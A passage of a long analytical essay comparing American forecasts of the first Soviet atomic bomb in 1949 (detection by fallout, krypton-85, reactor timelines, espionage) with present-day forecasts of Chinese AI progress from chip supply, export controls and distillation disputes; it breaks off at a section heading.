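Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so fuel cooled for 16 days contains about 600 times as much of it as fuel cooled for 90 days. The scrubbers normally removed about 90% of the iodine, so turning them off raised the release another tenfold. According to GAO, the planners chose the short cooling time to imitate Soviet operations, which they presumed were less careful. But the Soviets initially cooled their fuel for longer than that, 30 to 40 days, which would have left between a third and an eighth as much iodine as at Hanford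 that night.

Bad weather kept the gases around the site for several days. They contaminated the instruments, so the workers had trouble telling radioactivity in the air from radioactivity on their equipment. They also lost a weather balloon, and some air pumps failed. Even so, a plane detected the gases more than 100 miles away. The scientists thought the range might have been up to ten times greater in good weather.

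A detection range of 1,000 miles would still have been too short, because the Soviet production site in the Urals was farther than that from the nearest foreign border. An ordinary release there would also have been weaker than the Green Run. ACHRE likewise judged that production plants released too little radioactivity to detect from outside Soviet airspace, and flying inside it was dangerous. Instruments that an agent could use on the ground near a suspected plant may have been a more realistic aim.

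The experiment was also a poor calibration. To estimate production from measurements downwind, scientists need to know how much gas left the chimney. The planners had predicted about 4,000 curies of iodine-131 (a curie is 37 billion decays a second), and the recorded figure was about 7,800. GAO cites a 1992 recalculation that raised it to about 11,000. ACHRE found no mention of the Green Run in the classified histories of the Air Force's atomic intelligence work, and a 1952 report on intelligence methods mentioned it only in a list of times a certain instrument had been used.

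After the release, readings on local plants reached 400 times Hanford's limit for permanent contamination, and iodine in some animals' thyroid glands reached 80 times the limit. No one warned the people living downwind, and the release remained secret until 1986. Hanford's manager of radiation safety, Herbert Parker, reported at the time that the risk had been negligible but that his staff would resist another such release.

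Reducing a plant's emissions could also make it harder to detect. Hanford had introduced longer cooling and better scrubbers to protect workers and neighbours, and by 1949 these had cut daily iodine emissions from normal operations to a thousandth of their wartime peak. In 1948 the Defense Department had objected to publishing even a general description of these methods, because the Soviet Union might use them to hide its plants.

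### Krypton-85

Krypton-85, the long-lived gas that AFOAT-1 was trying to measure by 1951, is much harder to hide. It is chemically inert, so it passes through ordinary scrubbers, and it loses only about 6% of its radioactivity in a year of cooling. It also mixes widely in the air, so analysts do not have to catch a fresh plume.

About three in every thousand fissions of uranium-235 produce krypton-85. A natural-uranium reactor splits roughly a kilogram of uranium for each kilogram of plutonium it makes, and in doing so creates about a gram of krypton-85, or some 400 curies. If analysts know the total amount of krypton-85 in the atmosphere and can estimate how much came from other countries, then, after correcting for decay,

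Soviet plutonium ≈ (total krypton-85 − krypton-85 from elsewhere) / krypton-85 per kilogram of plutonium

Subtracting the American contribution from the total in the atmosphere magnifies the percentage error. Suppose the atmosphere contains 100 units, of which 80 came from American plants, and each figure could be wrong by 5%. The Soviet share is then 20 units, give or take about 6, an uncertainty of nearly a third. The method is therefore least reliable when the other country's programme is small, as the Soviet one was in 1949.

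Even an exact figure for plutonium would not give the number of bombs, which also depends on how much goes into each one and how much has not yet been used. Analysts would also miss bombs made from enriched uranium, because enrichment involves no fission and so releases no krypton-85. But they would still have a physical measurement to compare with estimates based on ore. *Nuisance to nemesis*, a history of fallout and atomic intelligence, credits the detection system with quantitative intelligence on the Soviet stockpile that strongly influenced early national estimates and the growth of the American bomber force.

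### Underground tests

Most of the evidence from Joe-1 was available because the bomb had exploded above ground. A buried bomb makes the same fission products, but it melts the surrounding rock. As the rock cools, it forms a glass that traps most of the solid elements, including the cerium, zirconium and plutonium that chemists would want. Gases such as xenon and krypton can still escape through cracks or a badly plugged shaft.

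If the seal holds for a month, about 98% of the xenon-133 decays underground. Krypton-85 lasts much longer, but a bomb that splits a kilogram of material makes less than a gram of it. A reprocessing plant releases about as much for each kilogram of plutonium it separates, so a small leak is very difficult to notice among the krypton already in the air.

Burying an explosion makes it easier to detect by seismograph. Seismologists can estimate its location and size, but without debris they cannot identify the bomb's materials and may have trouble proving that it was atomic. Invention & Technology suggests that Soviet leaders did not mind giving up open-air tests in 1963 because these had revealed so many of their secrets. According to *Nuisance to nemesis*, the US Air Force favoured underground testing because fallout was turning the public against nuclear weapons, and moving the tests underground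 helped the Air Force resist a complete ban.

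## Why the forecast was wrong

When Joe-1 exploded, the reactor that had made its plutonium was nearly fifteen months old, and no American estimate had reported its existence. The table compares the main American assumptions with the Soviet programme as historians now describe it.

| Subject | American assumption | Soviet programme |
|---|---|---|
| First small reactor | Started in mid- to late 1947 | F-1 started on 25 December 1946 |
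| Production reactor | None identified by July 1949; firm evidence only of heavy-water production | Reactor A, moderated by graphite, started on 10 June 1948 |
| Plutonium separation | A possible plant, perhaps with nothing yet to extract | Enough plutonium for a bomb by August 1949 |
| Uranium oxide in hand | 514 tons in June 1947; 1,325–2,150 tons in July 1949 | Reportedly nothing to spare in 1948 once Reactor A had its first load |
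| Spying | No advantage that outweighed the shortage of good ore | Detailed reports on the American bomb |

The missing reactor mattered most to the forecast date. Reactor A stood at Combine 817 in the Urals, and the Wilson Center notes that the Soviet Union could hardly afford even one reactor. Its fuel spent about 100 days in the core and another 30 to 40 days cooling, so workers could not have begun separating plutonium before late October 1948. By July 1949, when American officials were wondering whether the suspected extraction plant had any material to process, most of the plutonium for the first bomb must already have been separated.

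Working backwards from the date of the test, analysts concluded in the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (25 October 1949) that at least one production reactor must have been running since about October 1948. That was ten or eleven months before the test. The American interval had been just under ten months, so the analysts were probably still basing their estimates on the Manhattan Project. The Soviet reactor had actually started four months earlier than they thought. The Soviet interval was longer partly because corrosion and leaks had forced the operators to shut Reactor A down for repairs.

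### Where the uranium came from

Soviet teams seized some 300 tons of uranium in Germany at the end of the war, and mines in Saxony and Czechoslovakia were soon sending ore east. American analysts knew about those mines and by 1949 were counting their output, but they knew much less about mining inside the Soviet Union. Steury stresses the deposits in the Urals, relying on Charles Ziegler, a historian of the American detection system.

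The emphasis on the Urals is doubtful. The main Soviet uranium mines of the 1940s were in Central Asia, in the mountains around the Fergana Valley. The Urals were more important as the site of plants that used the uranium, including Combine 817 and the first enrichment plant. The analysts had a hint of the right region, since Adolf Krebs had told them about prospecting near Tashkent. Steury is right that they lacked direct evidence of usable Soviet deposits, but most of the ore they didn't know about was probably well south of the Urals.

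Soviet ore was poor wherever it came from. Steury writes that it often contained as little as 1–2% uranium. In June 1947 the Americans estimated that the Soviet Union had enough oxide for three loads the size of Reactor A's first, though some of it may have been in ore that nobody had yet processed. If that first load really took all the uranium in the country, the Americans had not underestimated the stock available for a first reactor. Their larger mistake was about how much more uranium the Soviet Union could find.

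### Ten months or nearly four years

Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA director, defended the forecast on 17 October 1949 at a closed hearing of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. According to Burr's summary of the transcript, Hillenkoetter said the estimate "was not too far off in the first place", because the error was only a few months. He did not think the CIA had been taken by surprise.

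Senator Brien McMahon, the chairman, later read aloud from the 1949 estimates, which gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Senator Eugene Millikin called this a "very bad mis-estimate". He complained that the country had lacked an adequate intelligence organisation and that Hillenkoetter had not assured him that it would have one in future. Representative Chester Holifield was more sympathetic, saying that you could not order intelligence out of Russia the way you order groceries in the morning.

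Hillenkoetter and McMahon measured the forecast's error from different dates. Joe-1 came ten months before mid-1950, the earliest date the forecast considered possible, and three years and ten months before mid-1953. Truman's public statement had the same ambiguity. In *The leak that brought the H bomb debate out of the cold* (2021), the historian Alex Wellerstein calls Truman's claim that the test matched expert predictions "not entirely true, but not entirely false".

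Historians, too, have sometimes confused the two dates. In a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, Vince Houghton writes that 1953 was the consensus for the "earliest probable date", a phrase that merges them. The Wilson Center says the test came nearly three years sooner than American experts had predicted, which fits neither date. Burr (2019) gives a range of one to four years, which roughly covers both.

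Hillenkoetter deserves some credit for the earlier date, since the CIA had told Truman in July 1948 that a bomb by mid-1950 was remotely possible. But his defence has a weakness even if the forecast is judged by that date. The analysts had called mid-1950 the earliest possible date, which in effect ruled out the test that took place ten months before then. The forecast would have been a near miss if they had called mid-1950 the most probable date.

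The defence is stronger if military planners had actually prepared for mid-1950. There is some evidence that they had:

- The State Department's covering note to the July 1949 estimate explained that military planners used these reports and wanted to be on the safe side.
- On 12 October General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in Akron, Ohio, that the test had come several months before the Chiefs' earliest estimates. His remarks appear in the New Zealand Press Association's *Soviet Atomic Explosion Will Influence Defence Plans In United States*.
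- Defense Secretary Louis Johnson said the government had already taken the explosion into account in its security planning, according to the Grey River Argus' *Atomic War Precautions in U.S.A* (1949).

Bradley's remark is the most useful of these, because "several months" fits mid-1950 but not mid-1953. But he spoke after the event, and both he and Johnson had reason to make the armed forces look prepared. Bradley also admitted that the explosion had come sooner than the high command expected and that the country would have to review its rate of military spending. On 1 October the Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee had completed an extended estimate for the Joint Chiefs' planners, so the planners evidently needed more than they already had.

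The people responsible for detecting a test did not plan around mid-1950, the earliest possible date. AFOAT-1's chart omitted it, and the board that was still cutting the detection budget in September could hardly have expected a test within the year. That date probably shaped some war plans, but other officials either never saw it or did not act on it.

The CIA soon stopped mentioning its most probable date when it discussed the error. ORE's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* of 20 September had repeated that date, mid-1953, but the version of 25 October compared the test only with mid-1950. A reader who saw only the October version would have thought the forecast was off by less than a year.

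### Geology and "hubris"

Willard Machle, the CIA's assistant director for scientific intelligence, was much less forgiving than Hillenkoetter. In a memorandum to Hillenkoetter on 29 September, he complained of "the almost total failure of conventional intelligence" in estimating the Soviet bomb. Steury, who quotes the memorandum, explains that Machle meant the estimates of uranium inside the Soviet Union, which Machle considered "predicated entirely on geologic reasoning" from prewar data.

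This was a fair criticism of the 1947 ore figures. By July 1949 it applied to much less of the supply, because more than four fifths of the estimated annual output came from outside the Soviet Union and the analysts were using reports about working mines. Machle was also not a neutral judge, since the report of 24 August, the last before the test, had come from his own Office of Scientific Intelligence.

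Better geological information would not have changed the forecast date much, because the analysts already believed the Soviet Union had several times the uranium a first reactor needed. Machle's explanation therefore mainly explains errors about the size of the programme. It explains the date only to the extent that the analysts inferred from poor ore that everything in the Soviet programme would go slowly.

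Lowenhaupt accuses the analysts of "hubris" for trusting the same ore figures over the Bitterfeld calcium order, so his criticism too applies mainly to their estimate of the programme's size. Only the February 1947 change in the calcium's purity limits could have improved their forecast of the date, by moving their starting point back about six months.

Steury offers a different reason for their neglect of Bitterfeld. Most of the analysts were scientists, who may not have been used to the "softer" information from secret agents. The analysts' behavior doesn't fit this explanation well. Much of the Bitterfeld evidence was technical, including chemical analyses, impurity limits and monthly tonnages, and they studied it closely for more than two years. They also believed some weak human testimony when it supported a late date, such as the report that slow progress had worried the highest Soviet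 authority.

### Klaus Fuchs and the other spies

At the hearing, Senator Edwin Johnson asked why the Soviets should "stumble on to the very best way to do this job" without help. Hillenkoetter replied that Soviet science was highly proficient. Part of the answer emerged a few months later, when British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked with the British team at Los Alamos. He had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb. Lobner writes in *CIA's 1950 Nuclear Security Assessments After the Soviet's First Nuclear Test* that Joe-1 may have closely resembled that bomb as a result.

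Fuchs was not the only source. David Greenglass, an American mechanic arrested in June 1950, had supplied details of bomb parts through Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. American intelligence had long known of some Soviet spying. Groves had warned Stimson about it in 1945, and a British court had convicted the scientist Alan Nunn May in 1946. But the analysts did not know how good the stolen information was.

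Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviets vary widely. Burr puts it at a year or two. D. F. Fleming, in *The Cold War & Its Origins, 1917–1960*, thought the spies had probably speeded up the bomb "by only a few months, if at all". He pointed out that the Americans had needed only a year to perfect its detonating mechanism.

These estimates depend partly on which stage of the work was slowest. Soviet designers could not build a bomb from a finished design until Reactor A and the separation plant had produced enough plutonium. If they could have worked out implosion themselves by then, Fuchs's description saved effort and reduced the risk of failure but did not bring the test forward by much. Reports on reactors and plutonium chemistry could have saved more time, because they covered the stages that determined when the plutonium would be ready. Burr's figure covers all Soviet atomic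 espionage, while Fleming's argument is mostly about the detonating mechanism, so the two contradict each other less sharply than they seem to.

Even Burr's figure leaves much of the error unexplained. If spying saved the Soviets one to two years, they would otherwise have tested their first bomb between August 1950 and August 1951. That is later than the forecast's earliest possible date, so spying could account for the whole ten-month error in that date. But it is still about two to three years before the most probable date, mid-1953. Spying could account for at most about half of that error, and for very little of it if Fleming was right.

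The same reasoning applies to German help, which historians think sped up the production of uranium metal. The Germans in the Soviet Union were valuable for their experience with metal and chemicals, which the analysts already knew about from Riehl's work at Elektrostal. Steury argues that German help should have worried the analysts more, because Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German wartime project, had been on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him. That is wrong, because Heisenberg's group had never got a reactor to run.

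### Soviet secrecy

The analysts missed Reactor A largely because the Soviet government worked hard to hide it. Bukharin describes these efforts in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, using published Soviet documents. The state security service, under Lavrenti Beria, built and guarded the main plants in closed cities that did not appear on maps. Residents could not telephone people outside, and censors read all their letters.

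Secrecy even determined the reactor's location. Planners had first proposed a remote site near the Ufa River. On 14 November 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, wrote to Beria that the water in cooling towers there would be about 80°C and give off large clouds of steam, especially in winter. A plant beside a lake would have enough cold water to do without the towers. Someone had objected that pilots could navigate by the lake, but Kurchatov answered that the area had many lakes with similar shapes. The builders moved the site to Lake Kyzyltash.

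The Soviet programme also relied on many workers who might talk. More than 20,000 prisoners were working at the site in late 1947. The security service avoided sending prisoners who would soon be free, and afterwards moved those who had worked there to camps at Vorkuta in the far north to finish their sentences. Soldiers on construction duty had to sign agreements to keep silent for 25 years. People in the programme called uranium by code names such as lead, tar and bismuth, which changed periodically. Mikhail Gladyshev, who ran the plutonium purification shop, recalled sending off boxes of plutonium paste without knowing how much was in them.

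The Germans were the greatest risk because most of them would eventually go home, so the Soviet authorities kept them out of work directly related to weapons. They also gathered them as far as possible in separate laboratories, such as the one at Sukhumi, and made them wait two years before leaving. This helps explain why the analysts' German sources had told them nothing about a graphite reactor.

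Secrecy is a good explanation for the missing information, but it does not explain why the analysts guessed late rather than early. An analyst who cannot tell whether a reactor exists should widen the range of dates in both directions. The 1946 estimate, which was based on the least evidence, gave a range of 1950 to 1953 without favoring the end of it. By 1948 the analysts had little more evidence about reactors, yet they had settled on 1953 as the most probable year.

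### The three added years

The calculation below uses the dates in the estimates to divide the 46-month error into parts. It starts from the actual date and adds each step that made the American forecast later. The analysts did not build their forecast this way, but the steps show which ones account for most of the error.

| American date | Basis | Months added to the error |
|---|---|---|
| January 1950 | Worst case of June 1947: American pace from a small reactor in mid-1947 | 4 |
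| Mid-1950 | Earliest possible date from July 1948 | 6 |
| Mid-1953 | Most probable date from July 1948 | 36 |

The last step, the unexplained three-year gap between the two official dates, accounts for nearly four fifths of the total. Some gap was reasonable, since large projects usually run late, but the Soviet Union had advantages the Americans had lacked. It knew from the start that a bomb would work, and it had Henry Smyth's official account of the American project, which the United States had published in 1945.

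The analysts forecast a long gap because they thought Soviet ore was poor, export controls were causing equipment shortages, the programme was going badly and spying had not helped very much. Many Americans also shared Groves's low opinion of Soviet industry. Hillenkoetter's praise of Soviet science at the hearing fits poorly with a forecast that had allowed Soviet scientists three extra years.

None of these beliefs was absurd, and some were partly true. Soviet ore was worse than Congo ore, and Reactor A did break down. But the beliefs were not independent, and the analysts had no way to estimate how many months of delay any of them implied. They also lacked a report on the production reactor that could have shown their total time estimate was too long. If they had learned in the summer of 1948 that Reactor A was running, even a cautious allowance for separation and assembly would have moved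 their most probable date up to 1949 or 1950.

### ORE's neglect and its abolition

Steury also suggests that ORE paid too little attention to the Soviet bomb. It wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was devoted to the subject. From 1948 its analysts were preoccupied with the Berlin blockade and a possible communist election victory in Italy. Burr agrees that atomic work became marginal at ORE.

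But this count leaves out the half-yearly atomic estimates, which a separate group of specialists prepared with other agencies. Those specialists had worked on little else for years. The generalists who wrote about Soviet intentions did neglect the subject, but that does not explain why the specialists chose mid-1953. More attention from senior analysts might have led someone to ask for the reasoning behind the three-year gap, but it could not have revealed when Reactor A started.

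The CIA's ORE paper of 20 September is better evidence of poor coordination. It still forecast the first Soviet bomb as a future event, although Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, had warned Truman about radioactive air eleven days earlier and the Bush panel had already accepted that a bomb had exploded. Burr blames the paper on ORE's distance from scientific intelligence. Security rules may have been as much to blame, since only people with a high clearance and a need to know were aware of what AFOAT-1 did.

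In early 1949, before the test, a committee under Allen Dulles, later CIA director, criticised the lack of coordination in scientific intelligence. It blamed the CIA's director for the wider failure to coordinate the agencies. The agency's historian Arthur Darling (1953), in *The Central Intelligence Agency*, disputed this and put much of the blame on the State Department, the FBI and the heads of military intelligence. The dispute matters more for the paper of 20 September than for the forecast. All the departments represented on the Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee had taken part in the July estimate, so they had coordinated quite well on the date of the first bomb, even though they all got it wrong.

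In late 1950 the CIA broke up ORE. Steury writes that ORE's critics cited its failure to predict Joe-1 above all other specific complaints, and its failure to foresee the Korean War that June had added to the complaints. He links the reorganisation to Hillenkoetter's departure at the end of the year, but General Walter Bedell Smith had already replaced Hillenkoetter on 7 October, according to Ludwell Montague's internal history for the CIA (1971). The CIA divided ORE's work among several new offices, which it placed under a new Directorate of Intelligence in 1952.

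The change affected atomic forecasting less than ORE's reputation would suggest, because ORE had already stopped producing the atomic estimates. In January 1950 the CIA sent McMahon the next half-yearly report (CIA, 1950), written by the same interagency group under the name Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee. That July, five months after Fuchs's arrest, the CIA still claimed in its half-yearly estimate that the Soviet Union had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project.

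## Forecasting a rival's AI progress from its supply of chips

Forecasters of Chinese AI estimate China's supply of advanced chips, much as American analysts in the 1940s estimated the Soviet supply of uranium. American companies design most of the best chips, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China.

Analysts count different models of chip in H100-equivalents. They divide each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, which Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, began shipping in 2022. The measure leaves out memory and software. Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip for the Chinese market, counts as about 0.15 of an H100, but its high memory bandwidth may make it better than an H100 at answering users' requests.

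### How many chips China has

The most detailed public count is *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. It covers chips acquired up to about the end of 2025.

| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
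| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented in foreign data centres | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents then in the world, or about 9% without the rented chips. This is consistent with *Geopolitics of AI*, in which the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from customs records and Chinese production that about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China.

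A second ChinaTalk analyst started from the work Chinese developers need their chips to do and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two analysts did not compare figures until they had finished, but the second admitted to a good deal of guesswork and thought they might both be wrong in ways that cancelled out.

Smuggling is especially hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. To estimate the total from these known cases, the analysts had to guess what share of the smuggling had been discovered, and they allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. They also made a separate estimate from the number of dealers in China and the volume each handled.

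Epoch's and ChinaTalk's estimates are only partly independent, because both borrowed from a model that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, built for 2024. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled that year, but that the number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. New evidence can also change these estimates substantially. ChinaTalk raised its central estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after American prosecutors accused employees of the server company Supermicro of diverting billions of dollars' worth of servers.

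Permitted imports, which should be easier to count, became harder to count in 2026. In January the United States began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200, which is as fast as an H100 and has more memory. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that by 11 May officials had approved 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested. Delivering all the approved chips would have increased the stock inside China by about half.

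Many of the H200 chips that the US had approved for China never arrived. Beijing was restricting imports to help its own chipmakers, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them. A forecaster who knew the exact number of licences could still have badly misjudged China's supply.

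Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s. It expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s, which would put Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the extremes of the estimate. Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. About 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out during the year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch's argument from a shortage of memory is more careful than the American argument from a shortage of Soviet uranium ore, because Epoch worked out how many chips Huawei could make with the memory from each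 source.

### DeepSeek and the chips for a single model

In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said that the United States was two or three years ahead of China in AI. That December DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released a language model called V3. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which works through a problem at length before answering. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 roughly matched o1, which the American company OpenAI had first released as a preview four months earlier. A week after R1's release, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day, as investors wondered whether AI needed so many chips.

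DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, in about 2.8 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $5.6 million. Meta had reported using about 31 million chip-hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024. V3 beat that model on most of DeepSeek's tests.

Many people took the $5.6 million for the whole cost of developing V3, although DeepSeek had said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and could not talk about them because of the export controls. He offered no evidence. His claim and DeepSeek's figure could both be true, since a company with 50,000 chips can use 2,048 of them for one training run.

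The forecasters would have been wrong even if China had no hidden chips. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese customers had legally bought about 116,000 H800s before the United States banned their sale to China in October 2023, and training V3 took less than 2% of that number. The Soviet Union likewise had far more uranium than it needed for its first bomb.

The largest Chinese models of 2026 still need only a small part of the national stock. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimated the training compute of Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot released in July. The usual approximation is

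training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token. Moonshot has not disclosed the number of tokens, so Cunningham assumed 35 trillion, which gives a little over 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. A cluster of 50,000 of Huawei's best chips could perform them in about 49 days, or between 33 and 146 days depending on how well it ran. Each of these chips is equivalent to about half an H100, so the cluster would be less than 1% of ChinaTalk's total.

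The final run may account for a fifth or less of all the computing that goes into a model. Allowing for this, Cunningham thinks a Chinese developer could create a model like K3 by relying mostly on 50,000 to 100,000 such chips for much of a year. It is less certain that a Chinese cluster could run reliably for that long. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a large model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips without serious interruption, but outsiders cannot verify this. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

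### A falling requirement

A copy of Reactor A would need about as much uranium today as the original did in 1948. But the compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance keeps falling, because developers find better training methods, data and model designs. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for language models had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months reduces the compute needed nearly threefold each year, and halving every five months would reduce it more than fivefold.

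Suppose a developer has a share *s* of the compute that a certain capability requires now, and efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year. It will reach that capability after

*t* = ln(1/*s*) / ln(*g*)

years. If it has a tenth of the compute and efficiency improves threefold a year, *t* is ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1 years. If efficiency improves sixfold, *t* is ln(10)/ln(6), or about 1.3 years.

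This assumes that the developer gets no more chips. If its compute doubled every year, a threefold improvement in efficiency would also cut the wait to 1.3 years. The formula gives only the time needed to match the leading developer's old capability, because the leader will have advanced in the meantime.

An error in the chip count also causes an error in the date the formula gives. The top of ChinaTalk's range is about 2.7 times the bottom, which moves the date by about 11 months if efficiency improves threefold a year and by between six and seven months if it improves sixfold. Changing the assumed improvement from threefold to sixfold moves the date in the example by about 10 months, so a forecaster who knew exactly how many chips China had could still be wrong by most of a year.

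### How far behind Chinese models are

Most measurements of the gap compare open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, with closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI used an index that combines many tests of ability and found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025, when Epoch AI estimated it at three months.

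This is only a rough measure of China's position. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, but the comparison leaves out any closed Chinese models and any models that American companies have not yet released.

The gap is wider on some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, suggested that the overall gap could reach nine months. This is a forecast based on an earlier estimate of three to six months and the possible effects of recent American restrictions.

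All these lags are much shorter than the 1.3 to 2.1 years in the example. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer four months behind would have about 70% of the compute it needed to match the leader, and one seven months behind would have a little over half. If efficiency improves sixfold, the figures are 55% and 35%. Yet China has only about a seventh of the world's AI compute. Part of the reason for the difference is that one training run uses only a small share of the stock, so a developer can concentrate its best chips on a single model. Chinese developers also have skilled engineers and can learn from published research. American companies say Chinese developers have also copied their models.

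### Copying a rival's models

The copying is mostly distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a more capable model's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. DeepSeek later denied that R1 had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the model underlying R1 contained some AI-written text.

The accusations grew more specific in 2026. In September, the American developer Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. Anthropic attributed the exchanges to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. In July, Moonshot had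 told a Chinese newspaper that K3's improvement came from the company's own changes to the model's architecture.

Both explanations may be partly true. The number of exchanges is evidence that someone was collecting answers on a large scale, but the figure comes from a competitor and does not show how much the answers improved any model. A source made a more telling claim to Reuters, that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5. If so, Z.ai had been relying to some extent on other companies' models. But the source was anonymous, and Z.ai was also facing new limits on chips.

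Distillation can save a developer work, but the developer still needs chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects the safeguards to affect mainly post-training, in which developers refine a model for particular tasks. The long initial run that gives a flagship model its basic abilities still takes a lot of compute. Klaus Fuchs's information had a similar limit, since Soviet designers still had to wait for plutonium. Stealing a model's weights would save much more work, because the thief could skip training altogether.

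### Where chip shortages matter most

American restrictions now also cover the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which make up more than a third of ChinaTalk's total. Since 19 November 2026, foreign data centres have needed an American licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese customers. These chips seem suitable for large training runs, although ChinaTalk thought they were too far from China. The chips in a training run communicate mostly with each other, not with engineers in China, and Reuters reports that Moonshot prefers overseas providers for training.

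Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then not appear until around the middle of 2027. The Americans could not take back the uranium ore that the Soviet Union got from Saxony, but the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer's access to chips within weeks.

Other companies are less exposed. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas chips, while several other Chinese developers train on both Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Even so, a delay of six months or more at a leading developer would be large compared with a measured lag of four to seven months.

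The shortage is more serious for widespread use than for training. A developer trains a model once, but every answer the model gives takes more computing, so ten times as many requests require roughly ten times as many chips. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions within days of releasing K3 because it could not meet demand, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). Users of DeepSeek's website and app ran into limits on their conversations from 15 November, according to Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026).

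American developers also face fast-growing demand, so these incidents alone do not prove that export controls caused the shortage. The difference in revenue is better evidence. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Lower prices must explain some of that gap, but a company that turns subscribers away is losing sales for lack of chips.

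This is a good argument for taking chip limits seriously, even if China can train a few models close to the frontier. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire opposes loosening the controls because he does not think Huawei can catch up with Nvidia. The H200 licences support his concern because the approved chips would have matched Huawei's entire expected output for 2026. But a Chinese company founder quoted in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* says businesses that only build applications on existing models have felt little effect so far. An analyst in the same report expects the restrictions to speed up the adoption of Chinese chips.

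Uranium, too, mattered more to the size of the Soviet arsenal than to the date of the first bomb. But spent reactor fuel has to be replaced, while a developer can train a model on its chips for two months and then use the same chips to serve customers. A company short of chips therefore has to choose between serving its current users and training its next model.

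## What outsiders can detect of AI development

A count of chips shows roughly how much AI a country could train, but not what it is training or whether it has succeeded. The United States faced a similar question about the Soviet atomic bomb, and settled it in 1949 by analysing debris from the first test. AI development also leaves physical signs, since the largest data centres can draw more electricity than the city of San Diego uses on average. But these signs reveal much more about where the chips are than about what the resulting models can do.

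### Construction

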